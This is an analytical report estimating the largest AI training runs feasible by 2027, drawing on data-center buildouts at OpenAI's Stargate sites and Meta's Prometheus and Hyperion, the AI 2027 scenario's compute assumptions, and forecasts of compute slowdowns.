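Most of Stargate's planned capacity will arrive too late for a model trained in 2027.

| Site | Planned facility power | H100-equivalents when complete | Earliest sign of capacity | Epoch's completion date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | 3.6 million | First building due for handover in late 2026 | November 2028 |
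| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | 2.5 million | First building due for handover by October 2026 | End of 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | 5.1 million | Foundations under way in spring 2026 | Late 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | 2.6 million | Foundations under way in spring 2026 | Late 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | 2.9 million | Foundations under way in spring 2026 | Late 2028 |

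A seventh site, in Lordstown, Ohio, will probably have no more than 0.3 GW. The chip counts are less certain than Abilene's because Epoch derived them from planned power and the trend in efficiency. For New Mexico, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects 5.1 million, compared with 4.6 million in the April review. SemiAnalysis doesn't expect the campus to have any power before 2029.

Some of the completion dates may be too cautious. For Milam County, Epoch AI noted that earlier projects had typically taken two to two and a half years from land clearing to 1 GW, which would point to about the start of 2028. It chose the end of that year because delays are more common than early finishes. Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* that OpenAI also leased a 10 GW campus in August from SB Energy, the SoftBank subsidiary building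 the Milam County site. If very large sites with their own power plants take two to three years, that campus won't affect a 2027 model either.

Shackelford County is the most likely of these to matter in 2027. Magouyrk called it Oracle's next gigawatt-scale campus. It is just across the county line from Abilene, so linking the two would be far easier than linking Texas to Georgia. Each of its ten buildings will have 140 MW of IT power. Epoch AI allows six months after a building's completion to install and test the computers, which puts the first one in service around mid-2027. If that building has the average computing capacity of the first eight, it would add about 350,000 H100-equivalents, a third of what Abilene has.

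The lowest trend target for December 2027 is 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP, three times what Abilene can do in 100 days. Abilene, all of Fairwater Atlanta at its present size and the first Shackelford building would together have 2.1 million H100-equivalents and would need about 145 days to reach the target. To reach it in 100 days, OpenAI would need another million H100-equivalents, and the most obvious source is Fairwater in Wisconsin.

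## Meta's Prometheus and Hyperion clusters

The size of Meta's data centers has so far been a poor guide to the size of its models, even though Meta owns the chips at its clusters. OpenAI, by contrast, trains on chips that Oracle and Microsoft own, and SpaceXAI rents out part of Colossus 2. Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) also point out in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* that Meta, unlike Google, has no cloud business competing for its chips.

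### Tents and gas plants in Ohio

Prometheus is in New Albany, Ohio, on a site where Meta ran ordinary web servers two years ago. *Meta Superintelligence*, a July 2025 SemiAnalysis report (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025), described how Meta was trying to build it faster than its rivals. Meta was putting up its own buildings, leasing others, ordering two 200 MW gas plants and housing servers in "tents", which are light structures with prefabricated power and cooling modules and no backup generators. Patel and colleagues thought Meta might have to stop some computing jobs on the hottest summer days.

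*Meta putting up tents across the US to house AI servers* (Morales, 2026) reports that a tent takes about three months to build. Getting power to it can take much longer. According to the timeline in Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, one of the northern tents had a roof by mid-October 2025 but was still waiting for the gas plant next to it to start at the end of August 2026. In the southern group, an infrared drone video from 31 August showed warm roof vents on four of the six tents, and about 69% of the neighbouring plant's turbine capacity was running. The two fractions are close, which makes this one of the better-supported figures in Epoch's timeline.

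Meta says less about capacity. *Inside Prometheus*, an article by Meta engineers (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026), puts the cluster at "hundreds of thousands" of GPUs in October, with about a million planned. Prometheus uses Nvidia's GB200 and one other Nvidia platform, and a third, based on the newer Vera Rubin chips, is due soon. Epoch assumes B300s throughout.

Analysts disagree widely about the final size. Kan and colleagues count 27 data centers on six campuses, one of them 75 to 80 km from the rest, and write that the cluster has grown from about 1 GW to more than 3 GW within two years. Epoch projects 1.02 GW of IT power in mid-2028, or roughly 1.4 GW of facility power. It generally groups buildings less than 10 km apart, so it may be leaving out the distant campus, but one campus is unlikely to account for the whole gap.

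### What Prometheus could train in 100 days

Epoch has sharply cut its estimates for Prometheus since June 2026. The table compares the old and new estimates. The last column uses the new ones and assumes the whole site runs for 100 days at 30% of its peak 8-bit speed.

| Date | H100-equivalents, June estimate | H100-equivalents, October estimate | IT power, October estimate | 100-day run (FLOP) |
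|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 92,000 | 87,000 | 76 MW | 4.5 × 10^26 |
| January 2026 | 410,000 | 419,000 | 368 MW | 2.1 × 10^27 |
| Mid-May 2026 | 680,000 | 419,000 | 368 MW | 2.1 × 10^27 |
| Late August 2026 | 840,000 | 536,000 | 471 MW | 2.7 × 10^27 |
| End of November 2026 | 1.0 million | 770,000 | 676 MW | 3.9 × 10^27 |
| July 2027 | – | 989,000 | 868 MW | 5.1 × 10^27 |
| July 2028 | – | 1,164,000 | 1,022 MW | 6.0 × 10^27 |

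The June version probably counted tents that looked finished but had no power. Meta may have counted them too. According to Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*, Meta had installed more than 500 MW of AI computing at Prometheus by June. Epoch now thinks only 368 MW was running at that time. Both figures can be right if "installed" includes servers waiting for electricity.

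In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Prometheus to reach 1 GW of facility power in May 2026. The current timeline puts that between January and April 2027, depending on how much power the cooling needs. In Epoch AI's June list, Prometheus was the largest data center in the world for most of March 2026 and again from late May. At the revised figure of 419,000 H100-equivalents, it would have been second to Amazon's New Carlisle site in March and fifth in late May.

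Even the November figure is a projection. Epoch last saw the site in drone images from early September, when the northern gas plant's turbines were all installed but not running. It estimated that the plant would start at the end of November, using documents that gave only approximate dates. So a 100-day run starting now could reach 3.9 × 10^27 FLOP, just short of the lowest trend target for December 2026, or 2.7 × 10^27 if the northern plant is late.

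Meta's engineers have published data on how much time a large run loses to failures, which forecasters usually have to guess. For Muse Wonder, the model Meta released in October, goodput (roughly the share of a run's time that goes into useful training) was above 85% in pretraining and above 90% in RL. Interruptions came once every 47,000 GPU-hours on average, which is equivalent to one every 28 minutes for a job using 100,000 GPUs.

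More than 11% of the accelerators at Prometheus had failed or were idle as spares, ServerNews reported in *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta✴, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026), citing The Register and Meta. If the 30% utilisation figure doesn't already account for spares and interruptions, together they lower the 100-day total from 3.9 × 10^27 to about 3.0 × 10^27 FLOP.

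### Hyperion and its financing

Hyperion, in rural Richland Parish, Louisiana, is meant to be much larger. Meta announced it in December 2024 as a $10 billion project. *Meta boosts investment in Hyperion data center campus to $50B+* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the budget later rose to $27 billion and then to more than $50 billion. The latest plan calls for 5 GW of IT capacity, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*.

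The Next Web's *Meta's $200 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana* gives a projected cost four times as high, probably because only the higher figure includes computing hardware. Epoch estimates that a gigawatt of server power typically costs $44 billion, of which $30 billion is for computing hardware. At those rates, 5 GW would cost $220 billion with the hardware and $70 billion without it.

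Meta is financing part of this through a $27 billion joint venture it formed with the investment company Blue Owl in October 2025, according to Blackridge Research's *Meta Hyperion AI Data Center*. The Next Web describes the financing as off Meta's balance sheet. The utility Entergy Louisiana will supply the electricity. In March 2026, Blum reported in *Meta orders 10 gas-fired power plants for its Hyperion AI campus* that Meta had more than tripled the number of gas plants it originally planned.

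### A completion date that has slipped by a year

| Date of estimate | Source | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Patel and colleagues | More than 1.5 GW of IT power by the end of 2027 |
| November 2025 | Epoch AI | First phase in January 2028, 5 million H100-equivalents when complete |
| May 2026 | Meta's pledge | Partial operations in 2028 |
| June 2026 | Epoch AI | 3.7 million H100-equivalents on 1 January 2028 |
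| November 2026 | Epoch AI | 2.8 million by 31 December 2028, 5.2 million by the end of 2029 |

The source for Meta's pledge is Pulse 2.0's *Meta*, which drew on Bloomberg's reporting. Epoch's figure for the planned total has hardly changed since November 2025, but Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* now gives a date for the first capacity that is almost a year later than the one in the June list.

The current date for Hyperion's first phase comes from the power supply, not from slow construction. Entergy expects the two gas plants next to the campus, which total 1,508 MW, to be running by the end of 2028. Epoch apparently based its estimate of 1,117 MW of IT power for the first phase on the turbines instead of the buildings, since the figure equals 1,508 MW divided by 1.35, an overhead that Epoch has used elsewhere. Kan and colleagues counted 1.5 GW under construction in July 2026, including three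 400 MW buildings that they call the largest in the world. A satellite image from September shows three buildings complete and their cooling nearly complete. If the 2028 date holds, the first buildings could stand finished for two years before they can run at full capacity.

Some of the computing capacity may come online sooner than Epoch's timeline shows. The timeline goes from zero to 2.8 million H100-equivalents in a single step, so it doesn't rule out the partial operations that Meta promised for 2028.

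On the usual assumptions, the first phase could complete

2.84 million × (1.98 × 10^15) × 0.3 × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP

in 100 days, nearly four times as much as Prometheus can now. The full 5.2 million H100-equivalents would give 2.7 × 10^28.

Hyperion would have come online too late for a model released in 2027, even on Epoch's old date of January 2028. A 100-day pretraining run starting then would have ended in April 2028, with RL and safety testing still to follow. With the capacity Epoch expected in June, that run could have reached 1.9 × 10^28 FLOP, about four-fifths of the lowest trend target for April 2028. On the new date, a year later, a run on the first phase would end in April 2029 and reach only about 15% of the lowest target, because the 4–5x trend is at 9.5 × 10^28 FLOP or more by then.

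Meta's best chance of a bigger run in 2027 may be in Iowa, where Kan and colleagues say it has leased a gigawatt from a large data center operator they don't name. Epoch lists no user for the QTS campus in Cedar Rapids. If that is the same site, Meta could have 3.5 million H100-equivalents there by late 2027, enough for 1.8 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days. Cedar Rapids also seems to be running late. In June Epoch expected it to have 990,000 H100-equivalents by mid-November 2026, but the campus was not among the five largest in Epoch's ranking later that November.

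### What Meta has said about the Muse models

Meta released Muse Spark, the first model in a new family, in April 2026 and Muse Wonder in October. It hasn't published the training compute of either. systems-analysis.ru's *Muse Spark (Meta AI)* notes that the launch materials for Muse Spark gave no cluster size, chip type, total FLOP or length of run. *Life After Llama* adds that Meta hasn't disclosed the parameter count or training data.

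The only number Meta gave is in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), which says that its new methods could match Llama 4 Maverick with "over an order of magnitude less compute". Maverick took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so matching it would now take less than 2.2 × 10^23. This isn't an estimate for Muse Spark, which is a far more capable model. Meta based the comparison on curves fitted to a series of small models, and didn't say whether it counted the compute for Maverick's much larger teacher, Llama 4 Behemoth.

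The timeline at Prometheus gives a rough upper limit on Muse Wonder's training compute. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) says the company trained the model there, and the site had about 419,000 H100-equivalents for most of the period before its release. The 4–5x trend reached 3.0 × 10^27 to 6.7 × 10^27 FLOP in mid-October. To reach the bottom of that range at 30% utilisation, Muse Wonder would have needed every chip at the site for about 140 days. The site had been that size since January, so such a run was possible, but it would have left no room there for experiments or for the updates to Muse Spark that Meta released in the meantime. Using half the site for 100 days would give 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, about twice Grok 4's compute and a third of the bottom of the trend range. That seems a more reasonable guess, though it depends entirely on the assumed share of the site and length of the run.

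Meta says Muse Wonder is built on "larger, stronger base models" than Muse Spark. It compared the two models on tasks it had focused on in post-training and on tasks it hadn't. For a given score on the first kind, Muse Wonder Full, the stronger of the two Muse Wonder models, did better on the second than the trend for Muse Spark 1.3 predicted. Meta attributes this to the base model. If that is right, more RL on a small model can't fully replace a bigger pretraining run, which is an argument for scaling up pretraining again. But the new base is both larger and better designed, and Meta hasn't separated the two effects.

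Lee and colleagues write that Meta is expanding Prometheus with its next frontier models in mind, but they give no size or date for those models.

### Why a leading cluster need not produce the largest model

When Muse Spark came out in April, Prometheus was the third-largest AI data center in the world, behind New Carlisle and Colossus 2. Yet Meta presented the model as a small first step, and Kan and colleagues write that it trailed DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, two open Chinese models released around the same time, on most benchmarks. Timing is part of the explanation. The site had fewer than 90,000 H100-equivalents in service until January, so most of its capacity arrived less than three months before the release.

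The best-documented reason is that Meta had restarted its research. Patel and colleagues attribute Behemoth's failure partly to changes Meta made to the model's routing and data mid-run. Meta then hired a new team and spent nine months rebuilding its pretraining methods. It now follows what it calls a "scaling ladder". According to Fortune (2026), this means Meta has to validate its methods on each generation of models before training a larger one. A developer that works this way will deliberately use less compute than its cluster allows, at least for the first few models. There is little reason to doubt this account, since it comes from Meta itself and Muse Wonder did turn out larger.

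Meta's recommendation systems and advertising also need chips. In early 2025 Meta told investors that most of its capital spending supported its core business, and Kan and colleagues still expected these uses to take a "meaningful portion" of its AI compute in 2026. Meta (2024) described its training clusters as running thousands of jobs a day for hundreds of teams. This is good evidence against treating Meta's whole fleet as available for one model, but weaker evidence against treating Prometheus that way, because Meta says it rebuilt Prometheus for training frontier models. Kan and colleagues also calculated that the superintelligence team's training compute is comparable to that of OpenAI and Anthropic through 2027, even if only certain well-known sites are counted.

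The cost of serving users may limit the size of the models that Meta puts in its products. Meta wrote in April that offering reasoning to billions of people requires efficient use of tokens, and it trained Muse Spark with a penalty for thinking too long. Subscribers will get Muse Wonder in the Muse app first, and Meta plans to use it to develop specialised models for everyone else. In August, Meta released a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Meta could still train a very large model as a teacher, and it doesn't have to serve its users from Ohio. Four smaller Meta sites on Epoch's list were due to have about 740,000 H100-equivalents between them by the end of June.

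Kan and colleagues also suggest a technical limit. A signal needs at least 500 microseconds to reach a campus 100 km away, which they argue forces Meta to keep pretraining within one region of the network and spread only RL more widely. The delay alone can't force Meta to do this, since exchanging gradients over far longer distances added less than 5% to each training step in Epoch's 10 GW study. Kan and colleagues also report that the Prometheus network will carry about 22 petabits a second in total, several times the 6 petabits a second that Epoch assumed for its connection. Lee and colleagues describe GPUs in many buildings as "functioning as a single machine", but don't say how many of them the pretraining of Muse Wonder used.

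## Training compute in scenario forecasts of rapid AI progress

In *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors published in April 2025, the fictional US company OpenBrain increases its training compute twentyfold in under two years. Its models take over the company's programming in early 2027 and the rest of its research a few months later. By the end of that year, they far surpass the best humans at every intellectual task. Lifland said in a 2026 interview on the AXRP podcast (episode 50) that he and his co-authors tried to be as plausible as they could at that level of detail, and that most of the details were individually unlikely.

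### The compute assigned to each fictional model

Agent-0, OpenBrain's public model in late 2025, takes 10^27 FLOP to train. By then the company has spent $100 billion on a network of linked campuses with 2.5 million H100-equivalents and 2 GW of power, which could complete a run of 10^28 FLOP in 150 days. These figures fit together. At 30% utilisation and an H100's 16-bit speed, the sum is

2.5 million × 10^15 × 0.3 × (1.3 × 10^7) ≈ 10^28 FLOP

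*AI 2027* describes a training run of 10^28 FLOP as a thousand times the size of GPT-4's, but it is only five hundred times the scenario's own figure for GPT-4, 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The later models' figures come from a supplement to the scenario, *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025), which multiplies the world's stock of AI chips by the leading company's share of them, the fraction of that company's chips used for training, and the length of each training period. The last column of the table shows the training compute that growth of 4–5x a year from GPT-4 would reach by the end of the period.

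| Model | Training period | Company's chips (H100-equivalents) | Used for training | Dean's figure (FLOP) | 4–5x trend (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | October 2024 to May 2025 | 0.6 million | 40% | 10^27 | 4.5–7.4 × 10^26 |
| Agent-1 | July 2025 to February 2026 | 1.6 million | 40% | 4 × 10^27 | 1.3–2.5 × 10^27 |
| Agent-2 | April 2026 to March 2027 | 5.3 million | 36% | 2 × 10^28 | 5.7 × 10^27 to 1.4 × 10^28 |
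| Agent-3 | March to August 2027 | 9.6 million | 24% | 10^28 more | 1.0–2.8 × 10^28 |
| Agent-4 | August to December 2027 | 14.4 million | 20% | 10^28 more | 1.6–5 × 10^28 |

Training compute grows about 5x a year from Agent-0 to Agent-2, which is the top of the historical range. It stays above the trend because it starts above it. Agent-0 has twice the estimated training compute of Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. Dean also counts 16-bit operations, and the same chips would perform about twice as many operations in 8-bit.

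Dean expected the world's stock of AI chips to grow 2.25x a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. This growth would combine a 1.35x yearly improvement in chips with a 1.65x yearly increase in production. The limits on production were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins memory and processors. The leading company's share of the stock would rise from about 5% at the end of 2024 to 15–20% at the end of 2027. Its compute would therefore grow 3.4x a year, and its power use would reach about 10 GW.

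This part of the forecast has held up well. OpenAI had 1.9 GW of computing equipment at the end of 2025, almost the same as OpenBrain's 2 GW in the scenario. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's chips amounted to 1.74 million H100-equivalents, 30% fewer than OpenBrain's. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, faster than Dean expected, and OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. If OpenAI's stock grew at a rate of threefold a year in 2026, it had about 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of September, three-quarters of what OpenBrain has while training Agent-2.

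### How OpenBrain divides its chips

A company with as many chips as Dean projected may still train much smaller models than forecast. Each figure in the table is the total for all training, including RL, over four to twelve months. Dean assumed that pretraining would fall from 60% of the total in 2024 to 40% in 2026 and to 10% or less in 2027. Agent-2's pretraining would then take about 8 × 10^27 FLOP, and the training for Agent-3 and Agent-4 would be almost entirely further post-training.

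| Use of OpenBrain's compute | 2024 | 2026 | Last quarter of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Generating synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 4% |

The first column describes OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs used a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute that year, or about 7% of all its compute. Epoch and Dean define training differently. Epoch excludes models that OpenAI trained but didn't release, while Dean's 40% may include them. Dean's example for 2024 is a pretraining run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which would have been only 12% of the 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP that Dean estimated OpenAI used that year.

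If OpenBrain gave its final runs 7% of its compute, Agent-1's training compute would fall from 4 × 10^27 FLOP to 7 × 10^26, and Agent-2's from 2 × 10^28 to about 4 × 10^27. Agent-1 would then be only slightly above the estimates for the largest models of 2025, and Agent-2 would match the lowest trend target for December 2026. The scenario's assumption about this share could therefore explain most of the gap between its models and the real ones. Dean's supplement does call its section on compute usage "a best guess not an informed forecast", and Epoch published its estimate half a year later.

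### How the authors graded their predictions

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), by AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario, concluded that progress in 2025 had gone at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Compute had mostly kept up with the predictions, except possibly for the largest training run. The group's best guess was that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, though it stressed how little outsiders know. In the scenario, OpenBrain had by then finished Agent-1, using at least seven times as much compute as the highest hardware estimate for GPT-4.5.

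Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned compute. Weighting all 15 equally would have raised the average pace to 75%, but the group averaged by category instead because it thinks measures other than compute are better indicators of AI progress. It wrote that most of its uncertainty about timing comes from not knowing how capable a model trained with a given amount of compute will be.

The missing large run doesn't seem to have held back progress in programming during 2025. METR, which tests AI models, tracks their time horizon, which is the length of the software tasks they can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would take. AI Futures Project calculates that the time horizon at 80% reliability grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of its original forecasting model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve it first published, which contained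 an error. Developers evidently improved their models in other ways, most likely by expanding RL.

In mid-2026, AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%. The new estimate leaves out the compute predictions for late 2025, so it can't be used to tell whether the largest run had caught up. It also leaves out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, one of which had been much too optimistic, so some of the increase may come from the change in what the group counted.

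The group's forecasts for full automation of coding have moved in both directions. The new model in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put it three to five years later than the old model did, mainly because it corrected how the old model treated AI's effect on the speed of AI research. According to AXRP's interview, the old model assumed that if AI made researchers twice as productive, software would keep improving twice as fast, even though each further improvement is harder to find. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the mid-2026 forecasts were slightly earlier still.

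### What a smaller run would change in the scenario

In the *AI 2027* scenario, by mid-2027 Agent-3 has made OpenBrain's algorithmic progress ten times as fast as humans could manage alone. Compute is growing only at its normal rate and has become the bottleneck, so OpenBrain decides against new giant training runs. It keeps training its existing model with RL and moves chips to experiments. Dean estimates that experiments would use more than 2 × 10^28 FLOP in 2027, at least as much as all of Agent-2's training.

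The forecast of what happens after coding is automated includes no training runs. Lifland told AXRP that it holds the supply of compute fixed and covers only improvements in software. For each step towards superintelligence, it estimates how long human researchers would need without AI's help, then divides that time by the speed-up from AI. A step that would take humans three years takes about seven months if AI makes research five times as fast. Lowering the extra 10^28 FLOP for Agent-3 or Agent-4 would not change this calculation.

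A smaller Agent-2 would matter more, because a model has to be capable enough before it can start automating research. If Agent-2 had a quarter of its planned compute, algorithmic progress alone, at Epoch's estimated rate of 3x a year, would take about 15 months to make up the difference. If AI had already made that progress ten times as fast, catching up would take six or seven weeks. So a compute shortfall delays the scenario by many months if it comes before research is automated, and by much less afterwards. Lifland said that the compute figures could be adjusted after the scenario was written without changing much else, which is reasonable for small adjustments but less so for a fivefold change in Agent-2's compute.

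Faster software progress still requires chips for experiments. In the newer model, unlimited programming labour would speed up AI research by only about 15x, as Lifland recalled, because researchers would be waiting for experiments to finish. Any further speedup would have to come from research taste, meaning skill in choosing experiments and interpreting their results. Whether progress can keep accelerating on a fixed set of chips depends on how much a tenfold gain in software efficiency improves the AI's research taste and how much more research the next tenfold gain will need. If the improvement in taste is larger than the increase in research needed, each gain comes sooner than the last. The group estimates the improvement in taste from surveys of how much human researchers differ in taste and from how quickly AI has moved through the range of human ability in other fields. Lifland said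 that both inputs are still very uncertain. The group estimates the increase in research needed from the history of AI progress.

In mid-2026, AI Futures Project also began to simulate the leading company's training run explicitly. A better algorithm improves a model only once the company has used it in training, and accounting for this slowed the forecast takeoff somewhat. The group wrote that it had become "increasingly fraught" to treat training compute as a single number that determines what a model can do.

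Daniel Filan, who interviewed Lifland, raised the more basic objection that someone with different intuitions could choose parameters that fit the past equally well but put the arrival of superhuman coding AI in 2045. Lifland agreed that this problem is unavoidable until forecasters agree on which trend to extrapolate and what level of it would count as automated coding. If so, even perfect knowledge of training compute would leave the date very uncertain.

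### An AI Manhattan Project

In August 2027 of the scenario, the White House prepares a plan to take other companies' data centers and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%, which is roughly 30 to 40 million H100-equivalents by Dean's figures. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), published by Epoch AI, estimates what a real project of this kind could train. It assumes that the US government would start the project, which would pool the private sector's AI chips and spend a share of the economy similar to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme at their peaks.

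One scenario forecast projected a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, the size that Epoch's 2024 study estimated would be feasible by 2030. This is 4 to 12 times the trend-based projections for the same date, the end of 2027.

Berg and Ho reached this figure in two ways. The first starts from money. Apollo's peak share of GDP, 0.8%, would be about $244 billion a year today. They assumed three years of spending at that level, with 80% going to hardware. A dollar bought about 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP/s of 16-bit computing speed, and they expected this to improve by 1.3x a year. A run of 100 days at 40% utilisation, in 8-bit arithmetic, then gives

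0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × ($244 × 10^9) × (2.2 × 10^10) × (8.64 × 10^6) × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP

In the second method, Berg and Ho extrapolated Nvidia's revenue from US customers to estimate that the US would have about 27 million H100-equivalents. They wrote that these would yield around 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days, but this total requires 65% utilisation. At 40% utilisation, the result is 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP, which matches their headline figure.

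Power is the weakest part of the estimate. Berg and Ho calculated that the chips would need 7.4 GW. They thought the government could use the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders first, to get this power from the 8.8 GW of new gas plants already planned for 2027. But 27 million H100s in 2025 servers would draw about 38 GW with cooling. Better chips alone would take about five years to reduce that to 7.4 GW at the 40% annual gains they assumed. They also list 40% utilisation among their power assumptions, so they seem to have assumed that the chips draw only 40% of their maximum power.

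However, utilisation here measures useful arithmetic, and a chip waiting for data still uses a good deal of electricity. Without the reduction for utilisation, the project would need 18.5 GW, about twice the new gas capacity. Epoch's projection for OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, due for completion in November 2028, implies that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 10.4 GW before cooling. A national project might find that much power by spreading the run over many sites, but Berg and Ho's conclusion that power would not limit a single site looks doubtful.

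The estimate is a maximum under favourable conditions, and Berg and Ho say they are not predicting such a project. They assume ample money and political support. They also note that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, that buying so many chips would push up prices, and that developers normally need time for experiments and trial runs before scaling up a thousandfold. The first calculation includes three years of purchases. One year of spending at the third year's prices would buy enough chips for only 5 × 10^28 FLOP, at the top of the trend range.

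This estimate depends more on the size of a single run than either the forecast of rapid progress or the forecast of slowdown does, because it assumes every chip works on one job for 100 days. The run would be about 6 × 10^28 FLOP with a third of the chips and 2 × 10^28 with a tenth, which is barely above the lowest trend target for December 2027. Even so, Berg and Ho estimate that pooling the country's chips would by itself make the largest run four to five times as big, equivalent to about a year of normal growth.

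### If growth in compute slows down

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) examined how METR's time horizon trend would change if companies could not keep expanding their compute. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon at 50% reliability doubled every seven months, while compute for AI research also grew exponentially. The study gives a reason to expect growth in both to slow together.

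In its model, time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute, and they become harder to find over time. After a while, algorithmic efficiency settles into growing at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experiment compute. This gives

growth of time horizon = 0.45 × (growth of training compute + 0.95 × growth of experiment compute)

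where each growth rate is logarithmic, so that it can be added to the others. Whitfill and colleagues estimated the 0.45 from two families of open models and took the 0.95 from earlier work on OpenAI. If a company divides its R&D compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, halving the growth of the total halves the growth of time horizon.

The compute projection uses OpenAI's own spending forecasts up to 2030, as The Information reported them in September 2025, and assumes that growth then continues at the 2029–2030 rate. It also assumes that computing speed per dollar keeps improving as it has since 2018. On this path, OpenAI's compute grows about as fast as before until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

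Delays are longer for harder tasks because a larger share of the progress toward them falls in the slow period. AI that can do a week-long task with 50% reliability arrives two years later than under the simple trend. For a month-long task, AI reaches 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80% reliability seven years later than under the simple trend.

The size of any one run matters much less. With the study's estimate of 0.45, a model trained with a quarter of the compute would have a time horizon a little over half as long, or roughly six months behind at the historical rate. A lasting halt in the growth of training runs would be far more serious, since time horizons would grow about half as fast if experiments expanded as before. The projected slowdown doesn't begin until around 2028, so even a disappointing run in 2026 or 2027 would add only months to delays of several years.

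The evidence for the 0.45 figure is limited. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes in Meta's Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, because the models in each family share nearly the same algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, a single slope explained about 91% of the variation within each group of results, and 95% after they adjusted for how efficiently each model had used its compute. But they estimated Qwen's time horizons from other benchmarks, and both families came out before developers began using large-scale RL. The largest models also gained somewhat less than a straight line predicts. A curve that allows for this lengthens the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven.

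The model also rules out the software-driven acceleration that *AI 2027* depends on. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute for experiments, not researchers' labour, limits algorithmic progress, so a company can't speed it up by running thousands of AI researchers on the chips it already has. They say their forecast holds only until such an acceleration begins, if it ever does. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth still reduces the growth of time horizon by about 45%, instead of 50%. Adding AI researchers could change much more, because their number can grow far faster than OpenAI's staff, which has been growing by about 1.6x a year.

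## Which assumptions drive the spread between projections

Published figures for the largest training run in 2027 range from Nesov's 6 × 10^27 FLOP to 2 × 10^29 FLOP for a national project, a factor of more than 30. Analysts mostly agree on how many chips the largest sites hold, but they disagree about how companies will use those chips, and some are answering different questions.

### Two runs on one site

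Colossus 2 had 1.475 million H100-equivalents in late November, with a combined peak of 2.92 × 10^21 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. The owner of such a site could give all of it to one run for 270 days, slightly longer than the economic limit of 8.6 months that Epoch AI estimates, and reach 35% utilisation. It could also give the run a fifth of the site for 90 days and reach 30%. The totals (own calculation) are

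large run: (2.92 × 10^21) × 0.35 × (2.33 × 10^7) ≈ 2.4 × 10^28 FLOP

small run: (2.92 × 10^21) × 0.2 × 0.3 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP

The large run uses 17.5 times as much compute as the small one. The share of the cluster used accounts for a factor of 5, the length of the run for a factor of 3, and utilisation for a factor of about 1.17. With 16-bit arithmetic, both totals would halve, to 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP for the large run and 6.8 × 10^26 FLOP for the small one.

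That gap is wide enough to determine whether growth has returned to 4–5x a year, though satellite images of the site would look much the same for either run. If both runs started in late November 2026, the large one would end in August 2027, near the top of the trend's range for that month of 1.0 × 10^28 to 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. The small one would end in February 2027 with less than a third of the lowest target.

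SpaceXAI rents out part of the site, so it can't currently do the large run. It probably keeps about 950,000 H100-equivalents, on which the large run would reach 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP, still 11 times the small one.

### The assumptions in order of size

The table adds the other assumptions and gives utilisation a wider range. The ranges are own estimates, chosen from the evidence for each factor.

| Assumption | Plausible range | Effect on the total |
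|---|---|---|
| What counts as a run | Pretraining only, or all training plus a teacher model | 8x (2–2.5x if only post-training is added) |
| Cluster share | A fifth of the site, or all of it | 5x |
| Construction delay | On time, or a year late | 3.3x (1.3x for three months) |
| Run length | 90 or 270 days | 3x |
| Utilisation | 20% or 40% of 8-bit peak | 2x |
| Training across sites | One site, or two linked sites | 1.8x for OpenAI, 1.2x for SpaceXAI |
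| Number format | 16-bit or 8-bit | 1.5x (2x at equal utilisation) |

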